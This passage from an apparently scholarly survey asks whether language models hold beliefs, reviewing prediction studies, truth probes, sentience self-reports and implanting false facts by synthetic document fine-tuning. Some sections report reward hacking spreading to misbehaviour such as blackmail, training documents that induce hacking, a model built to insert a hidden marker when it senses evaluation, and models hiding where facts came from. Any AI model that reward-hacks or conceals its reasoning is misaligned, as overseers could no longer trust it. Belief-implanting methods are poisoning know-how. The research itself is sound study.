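Stated probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean *z*. Smolin and Wilder fit one further constant to the data, which sets how widely the probabilities scatter. If this constant is 20 and *z* is 0.3, the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, about as much as models' answers varied when Yamin and colleagues repeated a question in the medical study.

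Some answers help predict others. Suppose *z* for a given patient is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and every question has a threshold of 0.2 and a *b* of 2. Before seeing any answers, an observer should expect the model to act 46% of the time. If it acts on the first two questions, the probability that *z* is 0.3 rises to 95%, and the chance that it will act on the next one rises to 72%.

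These restrictions matter because a single number can encode any behaviour if the function that decodes it is flexible enough. For example, thirteen yes-or-no answers could be the first thirteen binary digits of *z*, with 0.101… standing for yes, no, yes. Such a *z* would reproduce every answer perfectly without being a degree of belief. Wilder says in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's formulas build in versions of the sufficiency and monotonicity conditions from the medical study, so that *z* has to behave like a belief to predict well.

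### The cases and the questions

Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model reads a person's profile from a US health survey (for example, a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure) and judges whether that person has chronic kidney disease. Another domain is the game Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model reads a transcript of a game between leading language models, limited to what one ordinary player could see, and judges whether another player is a werewolf.

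The remaining domain is forecasting social science experiments. In one experiment, some participants read an article about rising share prices and others read an article about mobile phone networks. All then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year. The model predicts which group gave the higher average rating.

Three of the sixteen questions ask for a report of the probability, as a number, a choice among five ranges, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision. One asks only what to do, for instance whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve each set a threshold for acting. There are three ways of setting it, with four thresholds for each.

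| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2 or lose 1 | a missed case costs 2 times a false alarm |
| 20% | win 4 or lose 1 | a missed case costs 4 times a false alarm |
| 10% | win 9 or lose 1 | a missed case costs 9 times a false alarm |
| 5% | win 19 or lose 1 | a missed case costs 19 times a false alarm |

Anyone who maximises their average result would make the same choice in all three versions in a row. In the 20% row, let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. The bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive if *p* is above 1/5. Screening has an expected loss of 1 − *p* from false alarms, and not screening has an expected loss of 4*p* from missed cases, so screening is better if *p* is above 1/5. At a 30% risk, the bet gains half a point on average, and the expected loss is 0.7 with screening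 and 1.2 without. At a 10% risk, the bet loses half a point on average, and the expected loss is 0.9 with screening and 0.4 without.

### How well one number predicts the answers

For each of nine models, Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured success mainly by *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two patients about whom the model gave different answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

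The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. In Smolin and Wilder's plots of decisions against *z*, the weaker models' curves rose gently and unevenly, while the strongest models almost always acted above a threshold and almost never below it.

These predictions still relied on earlier examples of each question. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder gave every question with a stated threshold the same two constants, α and β:

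log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of the threshold)

Smolin and Wilder could then fit the formula to two of the three framings, such as probability thresholds and costs, and predict the model's bets without having seen any of them. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and combined the two tests. For the most capable models, predictions remained highly accurate in all of these tests, with concordance close to 1. For weaker models, predictions were considerably worse than when each question could be fitted separately. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of uniformity and use require this kind of transfer, which would be hard to explain if *z* only summarised the answers that went into it.

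For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers, with performance measured as concordance minus 0.5. For example, if all the other answers achieved a concordance of 0.95 and the stated probability alone achieved 0.91, it would provide 0.41/0.45, or 91%. This fits the medical study, where the strongest models' choices revealed only a little more than their stated probabilities did. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

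Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the real outcome, such as whether the patient was ill, beyond what *z* already contained. For highly capable models, the average relative discrepancy was below 5%. But for this check they estimated *z* from all sixteen answers, including the decision being tested, which makes a low discrepancy easier to achieve.

The sixteen answers may also be less varied as evidence than they look. Every prompt includes an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model can estimate the probability afresh each time and then apply whatever rule the prompt gives. Its decisions would then agree with its reports because it keeps reaching similar estimates. A dispositionalist could still count this stable disposition towards a belief, but a decision that the model reaches by writing down a probability is close to being another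 report.

### When equivalent questions get different answers

A model can respond to the way a question is worded and still have a single degree of belief, *z*. For example, a model might screen patients when *z* is above 0.2 but bet that they are ill only when *z* is above 0.35. With *z* at 0.3, it would screen a patient but decline the equivalent bet. One value of *z* explains both choices, even though they look contradictory, because each question has its own threshold.

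Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, whose thresholds differed between framings and from those in the prompts. Models often needed a higher *z* to act when the prompt described acting as a bet. Smolin and Wilder say this could be risk aversion, and they don't call it irrational. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily represent them as probabilities and apply the stated rule to them. The strongest models differed little between framings.

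The training study by Yamin and colleagues gives some support for treating the belief and the decision rule separately. They described the same costs in eight ways, including insurance, trading and a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one. Among models they had trained to answer directly, new descriptions made decisions less consistent with the stated probabilities but barely affected the probabilities. Questions on new subjects hardly changed how well these models applied the costs, but made their probabilities shift two to three times as far when costs appeared.

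Other framings still affect capable models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about matters such as medical treatments and investments. The prompt stated the probability either as a chance of success or as the equivalent chance of failure, and the model could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons overall, with rates of 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

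Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons. Smolin and Wilder used decisions with no third option, so they could not have detected most of these changes. They also didn't compare chances of success with chances of failure. Their finding that framing effects had largely disappeared therefore applies to thresholds, bets and costs, but not to wording in general.

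### Does the belief belong to the model or to one conversation?

Many copies of a model can run at once, and each may be processing different text. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the *model*, which is the trained network, from an *instance*, which is the network together with the text of a particular conversation. If two instances disagree about a patient, it isn't obvious that there is one believer with one degree of belief.

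They tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. For each case, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five separate times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 probabilities per case. On average, about half the variance in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, if the 25 probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages for the five pieces would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so would the probabilities that followed a single piece.

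In a second experiment, they asked all sixteen questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They predicted some answers from others that followed the same reasoning, and then from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning usually still gave fairly good predictions, so the instances had something in common, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally gave better ones, sometimes much better.

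Philosophers disagree about which of these entities could have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that David Chalmers, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman all reject the model as a candidate because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. Chalmers favours a *thread*, which continues through a conversation even if a different model takes over partway. Beckmann and Butlin take three candidates seriously. One is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Another is the part of a conversation in which the model keeps one *persona*, or consistent character. The third is the machinery that produces a persona wherever it appears, so a single mind could be present in thousands of conversations.

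On this last view, the same mind could believe contradictory things, since two users might tell it conflicting news. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that both levels help predict behaviour, with knowledge from training shared across instances and conclusions from reasoning specific to each. They did not vary the persona, so their results don't help choose between views that differ only about personas.

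The distinction also affects what *z* measures. In the main experiment, a different instance gave each of the sixteen answers, in a new session with its own reasoning. So *z* describes what the model tends to conclude about a patient, and any one instance may have concluded something else. A researcher testing whether a system is right about its own belief has to decide whether that belief is the model's tendency or a single instance's conclusion.

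### Is prediction enough?

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Interpretationists will be the easiest to persuade, because they think having a belief is mostly a matter of being successfully predictable in this way. Representationalists will also want to find the belief inside the model. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for beliefs there, using Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. When they steered a model's activations along the directions their probes had found, its behaviour reliably changed, but coherence was only moderate.

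Even if prediction is enough for *z* to count as a degree of belief, the belief may not be about kidney disease. All sixteen questions on a patient concern that disease, so *z* might instead measure how ill the patient sounds in general. Belief in kidney disease and an impression of general illness would both rise with age and high blood pressure. Questions about a second illness that tends to affect different patients would help separate them. If the same *z* also predicted the model's answers about that illness, it would not be a degree of belief in kidney disease.

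Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models chose as if they prioritised some attributes over others, but had only limited ability to report which attributes drove their decisions. A stated probability can therefore be a good guide to *z* even when the model's explanation of it is not.

Each task is also a single decision about something that is either true or false, which leaves few ways for beliefs to conflict. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, conflicts became more common as the events became more closely related. When fifteen models answered questions about a single share price, the profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the money staked. For GPT-OSS-120B it was about 0.2%. When that model forecast two share prices, adding questions about both shares together raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24% of the money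 staked. A model could do well on all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's questions about one patient and still give two related illnesses probabilities that cannot both be right.

### What a second hidden number would have to predict

In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, *z* produces both a language model's statements and its actions, and neither requires the language model to have beliefs about its own beliefs. A system without such beliefs could state its estimate of the patient's risk when asked and use the same estimate when betting, much as Shoemaker's George answers questions about his beliefs by looking at the weather.

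Suppose the system does have a second number, *w*, which is how strongly it *thinks* it believes that the patient is ill. If *w* always equals *z*, adding it to the statistical model doesn't improve the fit. But suppose *z* is 0.3 for two patients while *w* is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, and the system's reports depend on *w* while its bets depend on *z*. It will then tend to report a higher risk for the second patient but bet the same way on both. Its reports will predict one another better than they predict its bets, and a model with two hidden numbers will fit its answers better than a model with one.

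Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number in all 27 combinations of model and domain, and it made almost no difference to the predictions. This is evidence against a large, systematic mismatch between what these models report and what they act on. The models could still have accurate higher-order beliefs, since those would have no separate effect on these answers. The test also provides little evidence about higher-order beliefs that affect only answers to questions about the model itself, because all sixteen questions were about the patient, the player or the experiment. If a second number had improved the predictions, it might have reflected only a tendency to sound reassuring when giving probabilities.

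A second number could measure how settled a degree of belief is. Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* compares an ordinary coin with one from a dishonest gambler. You might give both a 50% chance of landing heads and accept the same bets on the next toss. In Pearl's example, the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. If you are certain that the ordinary coin is fair and each coin lands heads ten times in a row, your probability of another head stays at 50% for the ordinary coin but rises to about 54% for the gambler's.

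Similarly, a model might put the risk of kidney disease at 20% for two patients, one with a complete medical history and one with most of it missing. With a measure of how settled each estimate is, we would predict that the model will pay more for a blood test on the second patient and revise that estimate further when the result arrives. Smolin and Wilder's prompts offer no further tests or new evidence, so they could not reveal this difference.

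Yet a model could do all this with beliefs about the world alone. Pearl's bettor needs only beliefs about how the gambler made the coin, and the language model only beliefs about what the missing history might contain. Kyburg (2013) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that ordinary joint probabilities can always replace probabilities of probabilities. In the coin example, these would be joint probabilities over how the coin was made and how it lands. He notes that Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor disagreed, because they thought higher-order probabilities could capture psychological facts that first-order ones miss. But an experimenter who sees only the bets and the blood tests doesn't need higher-order probabilities.

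The second number would be evidence of a higher-order belief only if it predicted choices that depend on the system's own state when *z* and the evidence stay the same. In the example with two patients, the system would bet the same way on whether they are ill, but differently on whether it had given each of them a risk above 30% in an earlier session. As with the bets on the election, the experimenter would still have to rule out that these bets come from a general expectation about how models answer.

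Fleming and Daw's second-order model predicts that making a choice can change how confident a subject is. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment could not show this, because the AI model never saw its earlier choices, but their branching method could be adapted to test it. An experimenter could take one piece of reasoning, add a decision to screen in some copies and a decision not to screen in others, and then ask for the risk in each copy. If the reported risk was higher after a decision to screen, the AI model might be using its own decision as evidence about the patient. It might equally be giving an answer that sounds consistent with the decision, so the experimenter would also need copies in which the text attributes the same decision to someone else.

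## False facts implanted by training: measuring a belief whose origin is known

The number Smolin and Wilder estimated might have measured how ill a patient sounded rather than belief in kidney disease. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by implanting a belief themselves. They train a copy of a model on text that treats a falsehood as true, then ask the copy and the original the same questions. If only the copy answers as though the falsehood were true, the training is responsible. They also know what the text contained, so they can look for effects it never mentioned.

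Researchers who train a model on a false fact still have to show that the model believes it. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, this takes the same tests as for any other belief, and the model may still be playing a role.

### Forty thousand documents about cake

The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on thousands of machine-written documents that presuppose a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, usually one per model. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

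Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which bakers do this. A language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), for roughly $80 per fact. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to predict the text of both. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, which Llama saw but was not trained to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

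Nine of the facts were egregious, meaning they contradicted basic knowledge. These included the cake fact and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air. Five changed events from before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its original training text ends. In one, Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment on abortion that they actually rejected. The last five concerned events after the cutoff.

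Slocum and colleagues compared the documents with two other methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. For *mechanistic editing*, they used an algorithm that changes selected weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They first tested whether models used the facts in indirectly related tasks. For the cake fact, they asked models for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only through several steps, because an oven's temperature affects how long it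 lasts. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one. Models used the implanted facts after either prompting or training on documents, though they used egregious facts less. Mechanistic editing mostly failed.

The prompted model and the model trained on documents responded differently when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told both models that they had just learned something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. The prompted model correctly replied that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and kept defending this over several turns of debate. More reasoning also made little difference. In tests of six facts, another model, Qwen3-32B, changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues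 suggest this may be because nobody has trained such models to question their own beliefs.

They also told an ordinary model to pretend that the facts were true, which it did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it abandoned the subtle falsehoods and the false claims about past events much more often than the models trained on documents did. Because the stakes changed while the evidence stayed the same, this result favours the view that the models trained on documents believed the facts, rather than holding what Friedman and Duede call acceptance.

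The remaining measure was whether the model represented the false facts internally the way it represents true ones. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the false version of a fact as true and the real version as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which dropped the same claims under scrutiny, so passing this test is not enough to establish belief.

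For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, then trained probes to tell the false facts from the true ones. The probes identified most of the false facts they had not been trained on, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are weak evidence that training implanted a belief, because the model found many of those false facts plausible before they were implanted. When a probe did identify a fact as false, that doesn't show that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages and the probes may have detected that difference.

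### Why some facts took hold

Egregiously false facts were the hardest to implant. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Implanting worked better when the original model assigned the false answer a higher probability, and this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures.

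To find out what made documents effective, Slocum and colleagues began with poor ones, full of vague claims, contradictions and blanks in place of names. They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the invented world, or more direct about its facts, strengthened belief substantially, but making them more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. A notice at the top of every document stating that it was false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training on conversations in which the prompt told the model to pretend, however, prevented the belief from forming.

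A person who believed these documents despite the notices would be very gullible. The results suggest that repetition and consistency shape what these models come to believe far more than any judgement about the source. This process doesn't look like weighing evidence, even if the result later works like a belief.

Variety in the documents also mattered. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in indirect tasks. A researcher who relied only on these answers would have missed the difference.

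Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns later. Models that learn *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a task to earn its reward) can start to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting blackmail. Telling a model during this training that hacking is acceptable largely prevents the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. In tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model appeared to believe the documents, even when challenged.

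After learning to hack, however, the model trained on the documents misbehaved more than models that had never seen them. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views once they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations more reliably than they override existing ones. The belief they implanted was partly a value judgement, so implanting a plain fact, such as one about ovens, might work better. Still, an implanted belief can pass the usual tests of depth without affecting a model's behaviour in all the ways an ordinary belief would.

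### Facts supplied in the prompt

Implanting facts separately takes a new round of training for each one. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a prompt stating its fact. They then gave the model new false facts in the same format. One was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a trip to Canada's capital.

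They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this test, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The facts in these prompts were new but came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower for facts from public datasets. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about one fact.

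Sutradhar and Roger also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the lens's output. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, which suggests that it was not internally marking the false facts as false.

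Next, the researchers rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned to hide that the facts came from the prompt. Training models to make their choices agree with their stated probabilities raises the same difficulty. When the facts concerned the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger did not claim that it believed them, because it might have just been going along with the prompt.

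### From reactions to beliefs about oneself

Training can also implant a belief without the training text stating it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, drew on Aaron Beck's theory of how core beliefs about oneself shape a person's reactions, the theory underlying cognitive behavioural therapy. They trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each belief had about 343 reactions, at most 1.2% of which contained a word naming it.

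The researchers then used a questionnaire, written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six replies to each, one for every belief. They counted the reply with the highest average token probability as the model's choice. On kinds of question absent from the training, such as why something happened or how to cope with it, models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, from a starting rate of 17%.

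Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift.
- The questions whose replies resembled the training text least still shifted by 15 points in the model examined.
- Reactions that made the belief harder to guess spread it to other kinds of question in the same proportion as more obvious ones, though the overall effect was smaller.
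- A generally gloomy or cheerful tone could not explain the whole effect. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, models chose that belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% if tone were all that mattered.

Attributing the same reactions to another person, with wording that began "Sam thought", reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B from 22.0 to 16.5 points. Much of the effect therefore did not depend on presenting the reactions as the model's own. Training also changed the models' judgements about other people by similar amounts, so what they learned was not only about themselves.

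The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite belief. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, they answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. When "I don't know" was not an option, both versions scored about the same, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the difference. Models trained to believe they were worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own.

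Other predictions failed. The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and training on it increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, the opposite of what was predicted, and conformity did not change. Wu and colleagues also did not find that beliefs have more effect in situations related to them, or that the levels of thinking have an order, as Beck's theory implies.

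Feeling incapable is a belief about an ability rather than about another belief. The model might give the extra "I don't know" answers because it doubts its answers, or because it has become more cautious about giving them.

### Truth probes and what they might be tracking

Probes of a model's activations offer a third kind of evidence, besides what the model says and does. They are appealing because activations could reveal what a model takes to be true even if it controlled its words and choices. But researchers train a probe on labels they supply, so it may learn to predict those labels without detecting what the model believes.

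Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained on both the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies were still only 53% to 60% accurate on negated scientific statements.

They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that gives coherent probabilities to a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training reduces

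(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every sentence a probability of 0.5. But a probe can make the whole expression zero by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, whether or not they are true. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes usually did something close to this, and their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

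The formula also cannot recover degrees of belief. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

Better training data would fix some of these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a probe could still track a property that resembles truth, such as being both true and commonly believed. Coherence does not rule this out, because the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1.

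Even an accurate probability may not be what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions. He buys shares according to his own, so the reversed ones do not meet the standard of use.

Implanted falsehoods help distinguish a probe that tracks a model's beliefs from one that tracks the truth. If documents used in training teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe that tracks its belief should classify that claim as true, while one that tracks real baking temperatures should classify it as false. But the same documents also teach the model that people commonly say cakes bake at 450°F, and a probe could be tracking that instead.

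### Checking a denial of sentience

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, used probes, which they call classifiers, to check what models say about their own sentience, which is hard to test through behaviour. They asked open models roughly 50 questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, then asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general.

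They trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To separate what a model took to be true from what it was about to say, they included copies of each question with a prompt telling the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". A classifier could then do well only by detecting the right answer even when the model was about to give the wrong one.

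The table shows the average probability of "yes" in the models' answers, followed by the figure from the most reliable classifier.

| Model | Humans | Language models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen to answer "yes" to everything, it claimed to be sentient, but this classifier still gave "yes" a probability below 0.35. A second classifier's estimate rose from about 0.15 to 0.77, largely following the model's words. A third was similarly unreliable, and both were less accurate on the questions with known answers.

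Oddly, GPT-OSS-20B answered "yes" 71% of the time when asked about its hearing, smell, touch or taste, and the classifier agreed. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes took "you" to mean the user.

Cameron Berg and colleagues found a Llama model claimed consciousness more often when they suppressed internal features associated with deception or role-play. Kaiser and Enderby suggest those features may reflect compliance with the model's training. Suppressing them might then change what the model believes, rather than stop it from lying.

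These results are evidence that the denials are not lies, as long as the classifier works as well on sentience as on bruises. Nobody can check this directly, because there are no agreed answers about machine sentience to test the classifier on. If developers have taught a model that "no" is the accepted answer, a classifier that detects accepted answers would give the same results. A model that sincerely believes it is not sentient could also be wrong.

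### Implanting a belief about a belief

Slocum and colleagues also asked models to identify the false information in their recent training. Models trained without the tag and web pages sometimes named the right subject, but they named it about as often when asked for recently learned *true* information. Their answers therefore probably reflected the subject's prominence in their processing rather than an ability to detect the implanted belief. Adding the tag and web pages almost eliminated the effect.

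Researchers could test this more directly by training four copies of a hypothetical model. One copy would get documents that teach *p*, the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Another would get documents stating that the model believes *p*, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. Unrelated documents would keep the total amount of training equal. Each copy would then program an oven to bake a cake, a task that depends on *p*, and predict what temperature it would give if asked in a separate session.

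On a first-order account, the model predicts its answer by working out how hot the oven should be. This is the transparency method, which Shoemaker's George could also use. On a second-order account, the model consults a separate belief about what it believes. The table is based on the assumption that each set of documents teaches only what it is meant to teach.

| Documents | Oven setting on either account | Predicted answer, first-order account | Predicted answer, second-order account |
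|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| *p* | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F if the model detects its new belief, otherwise 350°F |
| "This model believes *p*" | 350°F | 350°F | 450°F |
| Both | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |

The accounts differ on the copy that reads only about its supposed belief. If it sets the oven to 350°F but predicts that it would answer 450°F, it seems to have a false belief about its own belief, which Shoemaker's account does not allow. It would have learned this from documents, though, much as George might learn about himself from a brain scan, so the result would not show privileged access. The model might also have learned only that a system with its name answers 450°F. If the documents never mention what it does with ovens, researchers could test this by checking whether it also predicts that it would set an oven to 450°F. Self-prediction experiments test for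 privileged access by comparing a model with outside observers.

The main flaw is that documents about the model's belief may also teach it *p*. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack rewards could change how much a model hacked rewards, even without demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents about a model's intended values affected which values it adopted in later training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes deliberately using such documents to teach a model facts that would lead it to include a chosen marker in its outputs.

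If the same happened here, the copy that read only about its supposed belief would set the oven to 450°F, and a belief about cakes would also explain its prediction. Researchers would need to check its oven settings before interpreting its predictions. They could also have the documents state that the model is *wrong* about cakes, but labelling plausible claims as false did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' models from believing them. Labels worked better for egregious claims, which is a reason to choose a *p* as implausible as the cake fact, but those claims are also the hardest to implant in the copies that are supposed to believe them.

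## Delegating and re-answering: games that reward knowing one's own answers

A model that describes its own beliefs may only be repeating descriptions it learned from text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted tests used on animals into two games. The model never has to describe its beliefs in these games, but it does well if it can act on information about them. In the Delegate Game, the model chooses between answering a question and passing it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see.

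The model still answers in text, but the rules of the game fix what each move means, such as the letter T passing the question to the teammate. In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman argues that such arbitrary moves make it harder for a model to succeed by imitating what people write about their own minds. He defines introspection as forming and using an internal state in which a subject, "I", truthfully takes some attitude towards another of its internal states. The model must form this state on the spot, so a memorised "I am moderately sure where the dish is" would not count. By this definition, introspecting on a belief requires a higher-order belief.

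### The Delegate Game

The model first sees a record of 50 questions that shows its own answers and whether the teammate got each question right, but not whether its own answers were right. It then gets new questions from the same set and has to maximise the number that the team gets right. The teammate is fictional, so Ackerman can choose how accurate it is.

Suppose the model and the teammate would each get 50 of 100 questions right, and the teammate would get half of the questions the model would miss. If the model passes on exactly the 50 it would miss, it gets the other 50 right and the teammate gets 25 right, so the team scores 75%. If it passes on 50 at random, each gets 25 right on average and the team scores 50%.

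Ackerman first gave each model all the questions in a *baseline test* to find out which ones it would miss. He used 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA test and 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. He also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. On average, models correctly answered about 48% of the multiple-choice questions and 23% of the short-answer ones.

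His main measure was the correlation between being right in the baseline test and choosing to answer in the game. A model that delegates exactly the questions it missed scores 1. But a model that has merely learned that long questions tend to be hard would also get a positive score, so Ackerman used *partial correlations*, which remove whatever such cues can explain. For a single cue, the formula is

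partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √[(1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)]

Here variable 1 is whether the model chose to answer, 2 is whether it had been right, 3 is how short the question is, and each *r* is the correlation between two of them. If *r*₁₂ is 0.35 and the other two are 0.5, the partial correlation is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.13, so most of the apparent self-knowledge would have come from the length of the question.

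Ackerman controlled for question length, the share of characters that were not letters, and labels that came with the questions, such as topic, answer type, or how difficult people had rated them. If a model also returned token probabilities (here, the probability it gave each answer letter), he asked it what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right and controlled for its answers.

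Being right is only a rough guide to how sure a model was, since it can be confidently wrong. Where he had token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used their *entropy* in the baseline test:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one letter has all the probability and 2 when four letters are equally likely. If a model gives one letter 70% and the other three 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36, whether or not the favoured letter is correct.

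### What the models delegated

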